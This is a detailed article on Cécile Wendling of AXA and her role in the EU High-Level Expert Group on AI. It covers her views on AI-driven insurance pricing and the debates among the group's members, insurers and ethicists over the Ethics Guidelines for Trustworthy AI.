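# Cécile Wendling and the EU High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence

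## Wendling's seat on the expert group

Cécile Wendling, a sociologist of risk, was head of foresight at the French insurer AXA when she joined the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG). The group had about fifty members from companies, universities, consumer organisations and trade unions, and it advised the European Commission, the EU's executive, from June 2018 to July 2020. The Commission drew on the group's best-known text, the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), when it began to prepare AI legislation. Wendling's seat is of interest mainly because she worked for an insurer. Insurers set prices by estimating how risky people are, and AI lets them make much finer estimates. But little is public about what she did in the group, and claims about the significance of her seat can easily go beyond what the documents support.

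### From crisis research to AXA

Wendling (2017) described her career in *Assurance et nouvelles technologies*, a talk to a management seminar in Paris. She has a doctorate in political and social sciences and specialises in the sociology of risks and crises. Her first job after the thesis was at the French defence ministry, at the time of a White Paper that criticised the lack of strategic thinking about future risks. She then moved to the strategic research institute of the École militaire. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, she and Olivier Borraz, of the Centre de sociologie des organisations, studied how France might anticipate a similar accident.

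That study led her to foresight, which means thinking through long-term change early enough to prepare for it. Hugues de Jouvenel invited her to join Futuribles, a foresight think tank, where she worked for ministries and large companies, including AXA. She spent two years on the "Axa 2030" programme, and AXA then hired her, around 2014 by her own account, to run foresight for the whole group. Her post began in the Data Innovation Lab, AXA's unit for artificial intelligence, and moved to the strategy department after a year. She and four colleagues also formed a "Foresight Squad" that belonged to no department and chose its own subjects. It started with about a hundred interviews on how to insure driverless cars.

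So she came to the group as a social scientist working in foresight. Her account does not mention pricing policies or building models. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Cécile Wendling*, a speaker biography from her AXA foresight years, adds that she earned her doctorate at the European University Institute, taught at Sciences Po, and had been rapporteur of another Commission expert group, on foresight modelling. She has since changed jobs within the company. Polytechnique Insights' *Cécile Wendling* gives her title as Director of Security Strategy and Security Awareness for AXA Group and says she sits on the advisory board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

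### How the Commission built the group

In early 2018 the European Commission was about to publish an AI strategy that aimed to increase investment, prepare for social and economic change, and establish an ethical and legal framework. It wanted outside advice on all three aims. Its *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* gave the future group three tasks: recommending policy, proposing ethics guidelines, and helping the Commission reach a wider public through the European AI Alliance, an online forum open to anyone.

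The Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, chose the members. It asked all applicants for good English and relevant experience, which could be in technology, law, ethics or social science. For organisations, it also considered the seniority of the person they proposed. Members served two-year terms without pay, and there was a reserve list of up to 30 people to fill vacancies. The call was for up to 30 members. The Commission appointed 52 people (30 men and 22 women) from 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*.

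Thiébaut Weber, who sat on the group for the European Trade Union Confederation, later complained that "we don't even know the criteria", according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). The criteria were in the call for applications, but Sebah asked the Commission for the papers showing how officials weighed one applicant against another in *AI HLEG declarations of interest*, a request under the EU's access-to-documents law.

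The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. A Commission official opened the meeting before handing over to Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive and group member whom the Commission had chosen as chair. The group was to have two working groups, one for ethics and one for policy and investment. The *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* required the whole group to adopt any final text, by consensus as far as possible and otherwise by simple majority. Members who voted against or abstained could have their reasons annexed.

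Sub-groups did most of the drafting. The European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), the slides for a two-day meeting in Helsinki that October, shows twelve of them, four for the Guidelines and eight for the policy recommendations. Two rapporteurs led each sub-group. Two vice-chairs coordinated the work, Nozha Boujemaa for the Guidelines and Barry O'Sullivan for the recommendations. There were three writing deadlines between 21 October and 3 December.

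The group released its draft Guidelines on 18 December 2018 and took public comments through the AI Alliance. It received more than 500, according to TALP (2019), a university research centre in Barcelona. The Alliance had 1,000 members when the experts first met and over 2,700 by the time of a Commission communication reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019).

After the Alliance's first assembly, in June 2019, the Commission extended the mandate by a year so that organisations could try out the Guidelines. The work on the assessment list ran through that winter. In November Andrea Renda, a member, told a European Parliament committee that the group would begin revising the list at its meeting of 16 December, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, evaluation list to reopen in mid-December* (2019) reported. The mandate ended in July 2020. By then the group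 had published four documents, which the European Commission describes on its page about the group:

- The Guidelines, final version 8 April 2019, define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust and set seven key requirements for it.
- The Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Recommendations), 26 June 2019, contain 33 proposals, many of them for EU institutions and member states.
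- The Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), 17 July 2020, is a voluntary self-assessment questionnaire built on the seven key requirements.
- The Sectoral Considerations, July 2020, explore how the Recommendations might work in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the Internet of Things.

The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) reports that over 350 stakeholders took part in the trial that preceded it. The sectors in the last document do not include insurance or any other kind of finance.

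### Fifty members, or fifty-six

Published counts of the membership range from 50 to 56, mostly because they were made at different dates. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) records 44 members present and eight sending apologies, for an original total of 52. Six months later, the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) still refers to "the 52 of us", but lists only 51 names at the back. Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Raoul Mallart and Reinhard Stolle had left since June, and Stéphan Brunessaux of Airbus and Chiara Giovannini of the consumer body ANEC had joined.

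The group's membership continued to change. In *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to a parliamentary question, Breton (2022) put the final membership at 50: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public authorities. He explained that the Commission had replaced members who left with people from the reserve list, where possible choosing someone with a similar profile.

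Three months after Breton, EUobserver counted 56 members: 26 from business, 21 academics, six from civil society organisations and three from public agencies. The article does not explain the total, but it names both BMW and Airbus as having had a seat. BMW was in the June 2018 announcement but not on the December list, while the Airbus member joined only after June. The total therefore probably includes everyone who ever sat on the group. The choice of figure hardly matters for the argument over industry dominance, because 23 of 50 and 26 of 56 are both 46%.

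### In her own name, or AXA's

The call offered three routes by which Wendling could have joined the group. A person could apply in a personal capacity, but had to act independently and in the public interest, and file a declaration of interests. A person could also apply to represent an interest shared by several stakeholders, but could not then represent an individual stakeholder. Finally, an organisation, including a company, could apply for a seat and nominate someone to fill it.

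The December 2018 list names her as "Cecile Wendling, AXA", and the European Commission's programme for the 2019 assembly has "AI HLEG - AXA" after her name. These entries do not show whether she was an independent member or AXA itself held the seat, because nearly everyone on the list has an affiliation and both kinds of member are listed in the same format. Renda is listed with the College of Europe and a Brussels think tank, but he told EUobserver that he was "an independent member". Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl is listed with DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, and DIGITALEUROPE (2020) described the association itself as the member.

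The Commission's public register of expert groups could settle the point, because the rules of procedure required it to show who sat in a personal capacity, who represented a common interest, and which organisations were members and who represented them. EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a copy of the register entry, gives the group's mission, tasks and call dates but doesn't list its members. The declarations of interest would also help, since only people appointed in a personal capacity had to file one. EUobserver asked for them, but the Commission refused, saying they contained personal data.

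The simplest guess is that AXA held the seat as a company and nominated her. If she had been appointed personally, she would have had to explain her job at a large insurer under the conflict-of-interest test, which applied only to personal appointments. The documents describe her only as "a member from AXA", so this remains a guess.

Wendling's working group is also unknown. At the first meeting, a Commission official explained how members would divide between the two working groups, but the minutes do not record which group each member joined. They show that every member present joined one small-group discussion on ethics and another on policy, so Wendling took part in both. In the European Commission's slides for the 8 November session, *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), organisers asked every member to join the core writing teams of two sub-groups and to tell the group's coordinator which ones.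 The slides do not list any choices by Wendling.

Wendling was not a rapporteur in that autumn's drafting. The slides use first names, and the "Cécilia" who co-led the sub-groups on regulation and on the assessment checklist was Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the only Cecilia in the group, not Cécile Wendling. The European Commission's *Agenda AI HLEG Meeting* (2018) spells Bonefeld-Dahl's first name without the accent.

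Wendling's later appearance as a workshop speaker at the June 2019 assembly faintly suggests that she had worked on the policy side. She seems to have spoken in the session on competitiveness, judging by the order of names in the programme. Several speakers in the neighbouring sessions had led the matching sub-groups for the Recommendations: Sabine Köszegi on skills, Fredrik Heintz on research, and Ursula Pachl on regulation. But the Commission may just as well have wanted someone from a large company on a panel about competitiveness.

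Wendling's attendance is certain only for the meeting of 27 June 2018. The secretariat had to draw up an attendance list for every meeting, but the slides and agenda for the autumn meetings name only rapporteurs. DG CNECT could replace a member who missed two meetings in a row, but did not have to, so her presence on the membership list that December and on the programme the following June is little evidence of how often she attended. The web address of Literal's online book catalogue entry for *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* includes her name among the credited authors, which is weak evidence that she stayed in the group to the end.

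Even a full set of attendance lists would not show what Wendling argued for. The group's deliberations were confidential unless a majority voted to open them. The draft Guidelines also carry a notice that the group produced them "without prejudice to the individual position of its members on specific points", so no sentence in them is evidence of what she thought.

### The only insurer in the room

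Nothing indicates that Wendling held a common-interest appointment, which would have made her a representative of the insurance sector. No document shows that other insurers chose her, instructed her or heard back from her. Insurers had one company in the group and no trade body, while other industries were represented by their associations. The December 2018 list includes Cristina San José for the European Banking Federation and members from Orgalime (the engineering industries' association), the German industry federation BDI and the Digital SME Alliance, but nobody from Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurers' associations.

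Wendling was the group's only member from an insurer, but calling her an "insurance-industry representative" implies a mandate that nobody has documented. The label has some basis, since she was the obvious colleague to ask about how insurers use data. Others with a stake in insurance had to make their case from outside. When the group was appointed, FERMA, the federation of European risk managers, publicly called on it to examine whether heavy reliance on AI could make organisations harder to insure.

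Three concepts are central to an insurer's stake in rules on AI. Risk pooling means sharing losses across a group of insured people, so that those who suffer few losses help pay for those who suffer many. Risk-based pricing means setting each customer's premium according to their estimated risk, which requires dividing customers into segments. Adverse selection occurs when an insurer charges everyone the same price and so tends to lose low-risk customers and keep high-risk ones.

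In her 2017 talk, Wendling said that if one insurer alone gives up a variable it considers unethical, it risks ending up with the customers its competitors do not want and eventually having to leave the market. Suppose half of an insurer's drivers cost it 200 euros a year each and the other half 600, and it charges them all 400. A rival that can tell the two groups apart offers the low-cost drivers a price of 250, and they leave. The first insurer now collects 400 euros from each remaining driver, who costs it 600, so it must raise its price or start sorting customers too.

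## Wendling's public views on AI in insurance

Nearly all of Wendling's public statements on AI in insurance date from before June 2018, when the expert group first met. In the earliest, a brief comment from December 2016, she said that insurers were moving from historical statistics to real-time analysis, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AXA's Cécile Wendling predicts the transformation of re/insurance* (2016). Her examples were telematics devices, which record how someone drives, and satellite data for parametric insurance, which pays out automatically when a measurement such as soil moisture crosses a set threshold.

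In a talk at the École de Paris du management on 17 May 2017, thirteen months before the group's first meeting, Wendling explained how this shift might affect customers. The talk is by far the fullest source for her views. The École published Élisabeth Bourguinat's account of it, so the wording may not always be Wendling's. When Wendling said "we", she usually meant AXA.

### Prices that are hard to explain

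One of her examples was AXA Drive, a phone app that starts when the user begins driving and scores how they accelerate, brake and take corners. Wendling said no insurer was yet using such an app to penalise customers, though some rewarded good drivers with cinema tickets or pizzas. AXA did not yet have enough experience with the app to link its scores to accidents.

Apps like this give insurers far more data than people can analyse. Insurers used to rely on statistics and the law of large numbers, under which losses come closer to the predicted average as an insurer covers more people. Learning algorithms now do the analysis, and in Wendling's account they change the list of variables on their own, so people are less and less able to supervise the models. This is a little too strong as a general description, because an algorithm can choose only among the data that people give it, and an insurer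 can freeze a model before using it to set prices. But when a model uses hundreds of variables, even the people who built it may struggle to explain why two similar customers got different prices.

That matters because an insurer should in principle be able to explain its prices. Wendling cited studies, without naming them, which found that customers more or less accept that an insurance agent's mood might affect their premium. They are much less willing to let a robot charge them 38.27 euros a month when their neighbour pays 25.12 for similar cover, since the exact prices give them no reason for the difference. The figures are her illustration, not data from a study. AXA's research fund took the problem seriously enough to create a university chair on how people receive decisions made through human-machine interfaces.

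She also worried about unintended discrimination. An insurer that segments customers by the colour of their car or the contents of their shopping basket can discriminate by sex without knowing it. If men buy more red cars than women do, an insurer that charges more for red cars will charge men more on average, even if its model doesn't use sex as an input. Since December 2012, EU law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums for the same new cover, but a variable like car colour could bring the difference back.

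Wendling also gave an example of one industry using another's data. A gas supplier in the Netherlands had demanded a deposit from customers with bad bank credit scores. She asked whether this was the kind of society people wanted.

### The insurer that acts alone

She answered that the industry needed an "ethical compass". She expected help from the European Parliament, which was studying how fundamental rights apply to robotics and AI, from the ethics work of the EU's data protection supervisor, and from the engineers' association IEEE. She also said AXA was convinced that an insurer's role is to pool risks, not to segment customers to exclude the least attractive ones. The company was rewriting its code of conduct along these lines.

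Wendling did not think one company's code would be enough. She wanted good practice to become a professional standard shared by insurers, or even imposed on all of them. Her reason was adverse selection. She also saw this as a danger for an insurer that refuses to create segments of fewer than ten people while its competitors create them.

A fuller example, again with invented numbers, shows how much an insurer can lose by giving up a variable that its rival uses. Two insurers each cover 1,000 drivers. Half of each insurer's drivers cost 300 euros a year in claims and half cost 900. Both insurers charge everyone 600 and break even, ignoring running costs and profit. Then one finds a variable that separates the two groups and starts charging them 300 and 900. The other considers the variable unethical and keeps charging 600. Its low-cost drivers can now save 300 euros by switching to the rival,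 and the rival's high-cost drivers can save 300 by switching to it.

| Share of these drivers who switch | Low-cost drivers at the first insurer | High-cost drivers at the first insurer | Its loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 0 euros |
| One fifth | 400 | 600 | 60 euros |
| Half | 250 | 750 | 150 euros |
| All | 0 | 1,000 | 300 euros |

The rival breaks even throughout, because each customer pays what they cost. The first insurer ends up losing 300,000 euros a year. It can stop the losses by raising its price to 900, but then its high-cost drivers pay exactly what the rival would have charged them, so avoiding the variable leaves its customers no better off.

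The insurer is still in business at 900 euros, so Wendling's further claim, that it risks eventually having to leave the market, needs an extra assumption. The insurer could hold its price at 600 euros on principle until its money runs out, or rivals could keep finding new variables. If the drivers who cost 900 euros on average are a mixture of people who cost 700 and people who cost 1,100, rivals who can tell them apart can attract the first group and force the insurer to raise its price again.

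### How far the argument holds

The example assumes that customers compare prices and switch whenever they can save money. Many don't, but this mostly delays the first insurer's losses. If a fifth of the remaining drivers who could save money switch each year, the insurer loses 60 euros per policy in the first year, 108 in the second and 146 in the third. A company with healthy profits elsewhere could bear a loss of 60 euros per policy for a while, perhaps until a common rule arrives.

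How well the variable predicts costs matters more. If it only separates drivers who cost 590 euros on average from drivers who cost 610, the rival can undercut the first insurer by just 10 euros. Few drivers will switch for that, and even if they all do, the first insurer loses 10 euros per policy. An insurer can therefore afford to drop a weak variable even if its rivals keep it. The same may be true of Wendling's tiny segments, because the claims of nine drivers in one year are mostly luck, and a competitor that bases its prices on them may get them wrong.

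An insurer may also lose little by giving up a variable if its other data carry the same information. If a model can infer a driver's sex from car colour and shopping, dropping sex from the data barely changes prices and so achieves very little. Wendling's argument about the lone insurer is therefore strongest for variables that predict claims well and have no substitute, which are also the ones where restraint would make a real difference to customers.

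Compulsory insurance protects an insurer only if every insurer follows the same rule. In France, every motorist must have at least liability cover, which compensates accident victims, according to AXA's *Conditions générales Auto Référence*. Low-cost drivers therefore cannot legally go without insurance, but they can still leave a company that acts alone for a cheaper one. If every insurer charges 600 euros, drivers who cost 300 to insure cannot find a lower price. If cover were voluntary, some of them would drop it.

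In the 2017 talk, Wendling also described Teambrella, an app through which, say, ten careful drivers could set up a common pot and insure each other instead of sharing risks with bad drivers. She saw this partly as a return to the origins of mutual insurance. Insurers that agreed on a standard could still lose low-risk customers to such groups outside the industry.

A legal ban on a variable deals most directly with her problem, since it binds the rival too. But as her car example shows, a ban on using sex does little if insurers may use close substitutes for it. A voluntary agreement may breach competition law, because competitors would be agreeing on how to set prices. That is a reason to take the "imposed" half of her proposal more seriously than the "shared" half. The EU later imposed duties on insurers that use AI for pricing, though the AI Act singles out life and health insurance,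 not motor insurance.

### Insuring driverless cars

Wendling was also interested in AI as something to insure. She argued in the 2017 talk that new technologies have always needed new kinds of insurance, and that sailors explored the world because someone would insure their ships. Driverless cars presented three difficulties.

Insurers estimate risk from past losses, and there was hardly any record of how driverless cars fail. Motor insurance was also built around people insuring cars they owned. In most scenarios Wendling had seen, people would use driverless cars without owning them, so insurers would cover whole fleets. If something went wrong, the fault might lie with the manufacturer, the software developer or the town that had installed the roadside sensors. An insurer would have to cover both the car and its interactions with other vehicles and the road.

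Wendling thought automation would affect more than motor insurance. She asked whether alcoholism would increase if people no longer had to watch their drinking before a journey, and whether this would show up in life insurers' mortality tables. She also gave the example of a building worker who borrows the robotic arms he uses on site to help a friend move house, and is injured when they malfunction. It is unclear whether this is a private or a work accident, and whether property or health insurance should pay. Asked where AXA could look for lessons, she pointed to aviation and the automation of landings.

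AXA addressed the same questions in company statements that do not quote her. In AXA's *#FastForward to the future* (2018), published two months before the expert group met, chief executive Thomas Buberl suggested that a personal car insurance contract might become a manufacturer's product liability contract, perhaps focused on cyber risks. That October, AXA (2018) announced a partnership to insure NAVYA, a maker of driverless vehicles, in exchange for data. AXA XL, the group's division for large commercial risks, insured many of the British start-up Oxbotica's trials and used what it learned to design a policy, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AXA XL innovates to cover sharing economy and autonomous technologies*.

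This is a sensible way to work around the missing data. An insurer covers a small number of closely watched vehicles, accepts that its first prices are partly guesswork, and improves them as losses come in. A few trials still provide little data on rare, serious accidents, or on a software fault that hits every car in a fleet on the same day. AXA XL's policy also addressed fleets by covering the companies that develop or use the vehicles.

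Liability is harder. AXA XL's *Autonomous technologies* lists even more potentially liable parties than Wendling did, including the firms that designed the hardware and the engineers who wrote the code. The company thought development should not have to wait until every such question was resolved. Britain, one of two countries Wendling had said were preparing legislation, settled part of the matter. Its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act makes insurers pay out first, as slides from the Insurance Institute of London (2019) explain, so the victim does not have to find out whether a sensor or a line of code caused the crash. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which leaves Wendling's question to the insurer and the manufacturer.

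### Personal prices and pooled risks

In November 2017, before her appointment, Wendling gave a written interview to a magazine published by INHESJ, a French state institute for security and justice studies. The interview appears in *L'entreprise à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle* (2017). In it, she was more upbeat about fine-grained pricing. She said "smart underwriting" helps agents and actuaries understand each customer and offer the most suitable product at the most competitive price, and that AI would allow AXA to sell more individualised insurance.

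Wendling did not think AI would remove uncertainty, since new technologies such as connected cars bring complex risks of their own. Even if uncertainty did fall, she said, the need to pool risk would remain. She also insisted that algorithms were no "magic formula" for knowing everyone's habits. Their use for prediction was not yet technically mature and had legal and ethical limits. Asked about ethics, she said the two concerns for the years ahead were keeping insurance's social role and deserving customers' trust with their data.

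Whether individualised prices contradict risk pooling depends on what pooling means. The insurer in the earlier example, which charges 300 and 900 euros, still pools risk, because most of its low-cost drivers will have no accident in a given year and their premiums pay for the few who do. But its low-cost drivers no longer subsidise its high-cost drivers. Wendling's statements are consistent with either kind of pooling. She objected to segmenting customers in order to exclude them, which is a narrower objection than one to risk-based pricing, the practice that Insurance Europe defends. She did not say what should happen to a driver whom no insurer turns away but who cannot afford 900 euros, or which variables she considered unethical.

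In her May 2017 talk, a year before the EU's data protection regulation was due to apply, Wendling imagined a customer who lets AXA use their age for prevention but not for calculating their premium. AXA's computer systems could not yet handle such choices, and she expected the necessary investment to be considerable. The company had set up a panel of outside experts on data privacy in 2015. Dansk IT's *Cecile Wendling*, an undated notice for a talk on AXA's work with ethical algorithms, smart cars and connected devices, also mentions privacy but gives none of her conclusions.

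### After the appointment

Only one substantive public remark by Wendling as a member of the group has been found. It is in the AXA Research Fund's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 24 September 2018, about three months after the group's first meeting and three months before the draft Guidelines. The fund was launching a guide to research on AI and trust, and the article identifies her as a member of the expert group.

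Wendling said the public debate had become polarised between a "solutionist" approach, which expects AI to solve all of society's problems, and an "apocalyptic" vision, in which AI threatens human autonomy. She wanted people to avoid shortcuts and treat the subject "in a truly holistic manner".

The first half of this remark fits with her warning ten months earlier that algorithms are not magic. But the remark does not mention insurance, and almost any member of the group could have agreed with it, whatever they thought about binding rules or banned uses of AI. Her 2017 talk is much more informative because she named a practice she objected to and explained why a company might be unable to stop it alone.

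Even less is available from later years. A 2019 speaker profile from Les Rencontres Économiques lists her as a board member of Impact AI, a French think tank on responsible AI, and includes the ethics of algorithms among her subjects, but it contains none of her opinions. The original of an interview on ethics and AI that she gave AXA in early 2019 has not been found. No comment by her on the published Guidelines, the Recommendations or ALTAI has been found in the French press, from Impact AI or in the records of events where she spoke.

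## What insurers and ethicists wanted from the Guidelines

Wendling's opinion of the Guidelines is unknown, but others with a stake in them made their opinions public. Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, feared that the December 2018 draft would make ordinary insurance pricing look unethical. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, thought the text prohibited too little. The final version of April 2019 gave the insurers part of what they had asked for and gave Metzinger less of what he wanted.

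### From ten requirements to seven

The Guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness means that a system works reliably and safely, and it is required because even a well-meant system can do harm. The Guidelines then set out four ethical principles, which the group derived from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions. Seven key requirements turn these principles into conditions for a system, and an assessment list turns the requirements into questions for the people who build or use it. For an insurer, the principle of fairness leads to a non-discrimination requirement, and then to questions about how the insurer tests its pricing model for bias.

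The draft had only two components, because it combined legal and ethical duties under the heading "ethical purpose". Many commenters objected that this confused law with ethics. According to Nathalie Smuha, who had coordinated the expert group for the Commission, a small legal task force then went through the text to separate the two (*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The expert group also dropped a fifth principle, beneficence or "do good", which Smuha lists among the group's most controversial topics.

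The draft's ten requirements became seven, mostly through mergers:

| Final requirement | Requirements in the draft | Example in insurance pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy | Staff can review and override a premium |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness; safety | The model predicts claims accurately and copes with bad data |
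| Privacy and data governance | Privacy; data governance | The insurer protects health data and checks its quality |
| Transparency | Transparency | The insurer can trace and explain a premium |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Non-discrimination; design for all | The model does not put a group at an unfair disadvantage |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | The insurer considers people who can no longer afford cover |
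| Accountability | Accountability | Auditors can examine the model and customers can seek redress |

The Guidelines are voluntary. They give guidance only on the ethical and robust components and assume compliance with the law, so an insurer has to look elsewhere to learn whether it may use a particular variable.

### The insurers' case

Insurers objected most to a passage on "citizen scoring". The AI HLEG was mainly concerned about public authorities rating people's "moral personality", but it added that even scoring in a limited domain, such as driving licences, should come with full information about its purpose and method and, ideally, a chance to opt out. Insurance Europe's *Response to the consultation on draft guidelines for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* urged the group to reconsider the passage. The federation did not want risk ratings to count as citizen scoring, because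 insurance depends on assessing risks accurately and pricing them accordingly.

This is doubtful as a point about definitions, because an insurer that rates a driver from one to ten is scoring that driver in a limited domain. Insurance Europe had a better argument about the remedy, which was that customers with above-average risks would opt out of risk rating if they could. It called this moral hazard, which normally means that insured people take less care, but the problem it described is adverse selection.

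Suppose an insurer has equal numbers of customers who cost it 300, 600 and 900 euros a year. It charges rated customers what they cost and offers anyone who refuses a rating the average price of 600. The 900-euro customers all refuse, and the 600-euro customers may refuse too, since they pay the same either way. The unrated group now costs 750 euros a head, so the insurer raises the price to 750, and the 600-euro customers ask for a rating. That leaves only the 900-euro customers, so the unrated price rises to 900 and they save nothing by refusing. A low-risk customer who dislikes surveillance would pay 600 euros extra for privacy. If the insurer had to keep the unrated price at 600, other customers or its shareholders would have to make up the difference.

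Insurance Europe also wanted the group to distinguish unfair discrimination from fair risk assessment, and to interpret fairness in a way that allows risk-based pricing. It gave the example of disability insurance for miners. Mining is dominated by one sex, so higher premiums for miners can look like a gender effect when the reason is the danger to their health.

In Wendling's red-car example, by contrast, a harmless-looking variable brings sex back into the price. An insurer can test for the difference. If female miners cost as much to insure as male miners, occupation explains the higher premium. If car colour predicts claims overall but not among men or women separately, it is only standing in for sex. Both tests require data on sex, even if the insurer may not use sex to set prices. Insurance Europe suggested that sensitive data might help companies find bias in this way. But its proposed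 safeguard for pricing was to remove legally prohibited factors from the decision, which would still let car colour stand in for sex.

The federation's last major concern was transparency. It accepted that customers should get meaningful information, but not at the expense of trade secrets or an insurer's methods for detecting fraud. It thought companies should be able to identify the main factors behind a decision, but that requiring them to make the reasoning clear to a layperson might be too burdensome. The point about fraud is strong, since a fraudster who knows what triggers a check can avoid it. The case for secrecy is weaker for prices, because an insurer can tell a customer that her postcode and past claims explain most of the gap between her premium and her neighbour's without giving competitors its model.

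The final Guidelines partly met these concerns. The group wrote that making a system auditable does not necessarily mean publishing business models or intellectual property. It now recommended letting people opt out of scoring where they could do so "without detriment", and otherwise giving them a way to challenge and correct their scores. This suits insurance better because a customer whose file contains someone else's accident can have the mistake fixed and still receive a rating.

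But the group did not exempt risk rating, and it made other parts of the passage stricter. The warning about rating people's moral character now covered private companies too, and all scoring needed a clear justification. The group also did not write that fairness must allow risk-based pricing. *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (Genicot, 2025) notes that the AI Act later banned social scoring but left other kinds of scoring legal, such as credit scoring. It is unclear how much Insurance Europe influenced the wording, since the group had more than 500 comments to consider.

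### Pooling and competition

Insurance Europe's reply was not a statement by AXA or Wendling. It was partly compatible with her emphasis on pooling, since the federation did not defend excluding customers, which she objected to. The federation defended "positive nudging", such as encouraging customers to exercise, by arguing that healthier customers make for better risk pools, whereas Wendling was more concerned with who could stay in the pool.

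Insurance Europe and Wendling disagreed more clearly about competition. Insurance Europe believed that existing regulation already ensured trustworthy AI in insurance, and that competition could also help. It reasoned that a company that obeys the law but behaves unethically will damage its reputation and lose customers. Wendling had argued that an insurer suffers if it gives up an unethical variable on its own.

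Wendling's argument is more convincing on pricing, because customers rarely know which variables an insurer uses. Reputation is more likely to restrain conduct that customers can see, such as refusing valid claims. Insurance Europe's ideal was a market with reliable ratings that expose unethical companies, but someone would first have to create those ratings.

There is also some conflict over customers' control of their data. Wendling's imagined customer, who lets AXA use their age for prevention but not for pricing, opts out of part of the risk rating. This would cause a pricing problem if the customers who made the same choice for health cover were mostly older.

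### Metzinger's red lines

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting the red lines, the uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, Chinese-style citizen scoring, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. In *No red lines*, Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the entire document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of DigitalEurope had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

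Pachl thought industry dominated the group, which had only four ethics experts by the article's count. She pointed out that the software company SAP was effectively represented three times: by an employee, through DigitalEurope, and by the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", or cultivating ethical debates to delay or prevent laws. In a commentary excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also dismissed trustworthy AI as "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy. Yet he considered the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

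The draft published in December 2018 already showed signs of the retreat from red lines. The relevant section was titled "Critical concerns raised by AI", and a note said that members disagreed about how far the listed uses were a concern. Insurance Europe was replying to that draft, so its lobbying on the text cannot explain the milder title.

All four of Metzinger's subjects remained in the final Guidelines as critical concerns. The group also wrote that some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, a system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's claim that the document contained no non-negotiable principles was therefore too strong. But a general rule against violating dignity is much weaker than a red line such as a ban on citizen scoring, because it leaves each company to judge whether its own product breaks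 the rule.

Smuha answered several of the criticisms. The revised text explains that trustworthiness also concerns the people and organisations behind a system. Every member signed the Guidelines and nobody attached a dissenting opinion, although signing meant supporting the document as a whole, not every statement in it. Smuha argued that because the group decided by consensus, no set of stakeholders could impose its views. This only partly answers Metzinger, because consensus also helps a determined minority keep something out.

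She had a stronger reply to the charge of ethics washing. The Commission had asked for non-binding guidelines, so critics who wanted binding ones should have complained to the Commission. In June 2019 the same group also recommended exploring binding rules for its critical concerns. That would be odd if the guidelines were meant to prevent legislation, though individual members could still have hoped to delay it.

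Smuha added that on the most controversial points, the divisions often did not follow stakeholder groups. One of these points was whether to include long-term risks such as conscious machines or AI with human-level general abilities, which members debated until the last hour of their last meeting. Klöver and Fanta's reporting supports her. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in, and the examples ended up in a footnote. The dispute over red lines was separate. Smuha does not discuss who wanted the term "red lines" removed, so she does not contradict Metzinger and Pachl's main accusation.

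Neither the article nor Smuha's paper mentions Wendling or AXA. Klöver and Fanta's "industry representatives" could include an AXA employee, but this is not evidence that Wendling joined the push against red lines.

### The missing insurance example

In the draft, the expert group had also promised to adapt the assessment list to four use cases: healthcare, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling and law enforcement. Insurance Europe considered the first three relevant to its industry and asked for a second consultation so that it could comment on them.

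None of the four appeared in the final Guidelines, and Smuha's account of the drafting includes no second consultation. She explains that the group wanted to test the list on a few use cases before releasing it, but could not within its nine-month deadline. The group proposed a pilot instead, and the Commission agreed.

That explains the omission in April 2019, but not why insurance premiums were still missing in July 2020. ALTAI is a general list for any AI system, and the Sectoral Considerations of the same month do not cover insurance. No explanation specific to insurance has been found. To work through the example, the group would have had to say whether an insurer may fairly charge sick people more, and its members may well have disagreed.

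The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time it opened (Wiggin, 2019), and over 350 stakeholders took part. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), participants could complete a survey or send comments through the AI Alliance, and the group held longer interviews with selected organisations to learn about different sectors.

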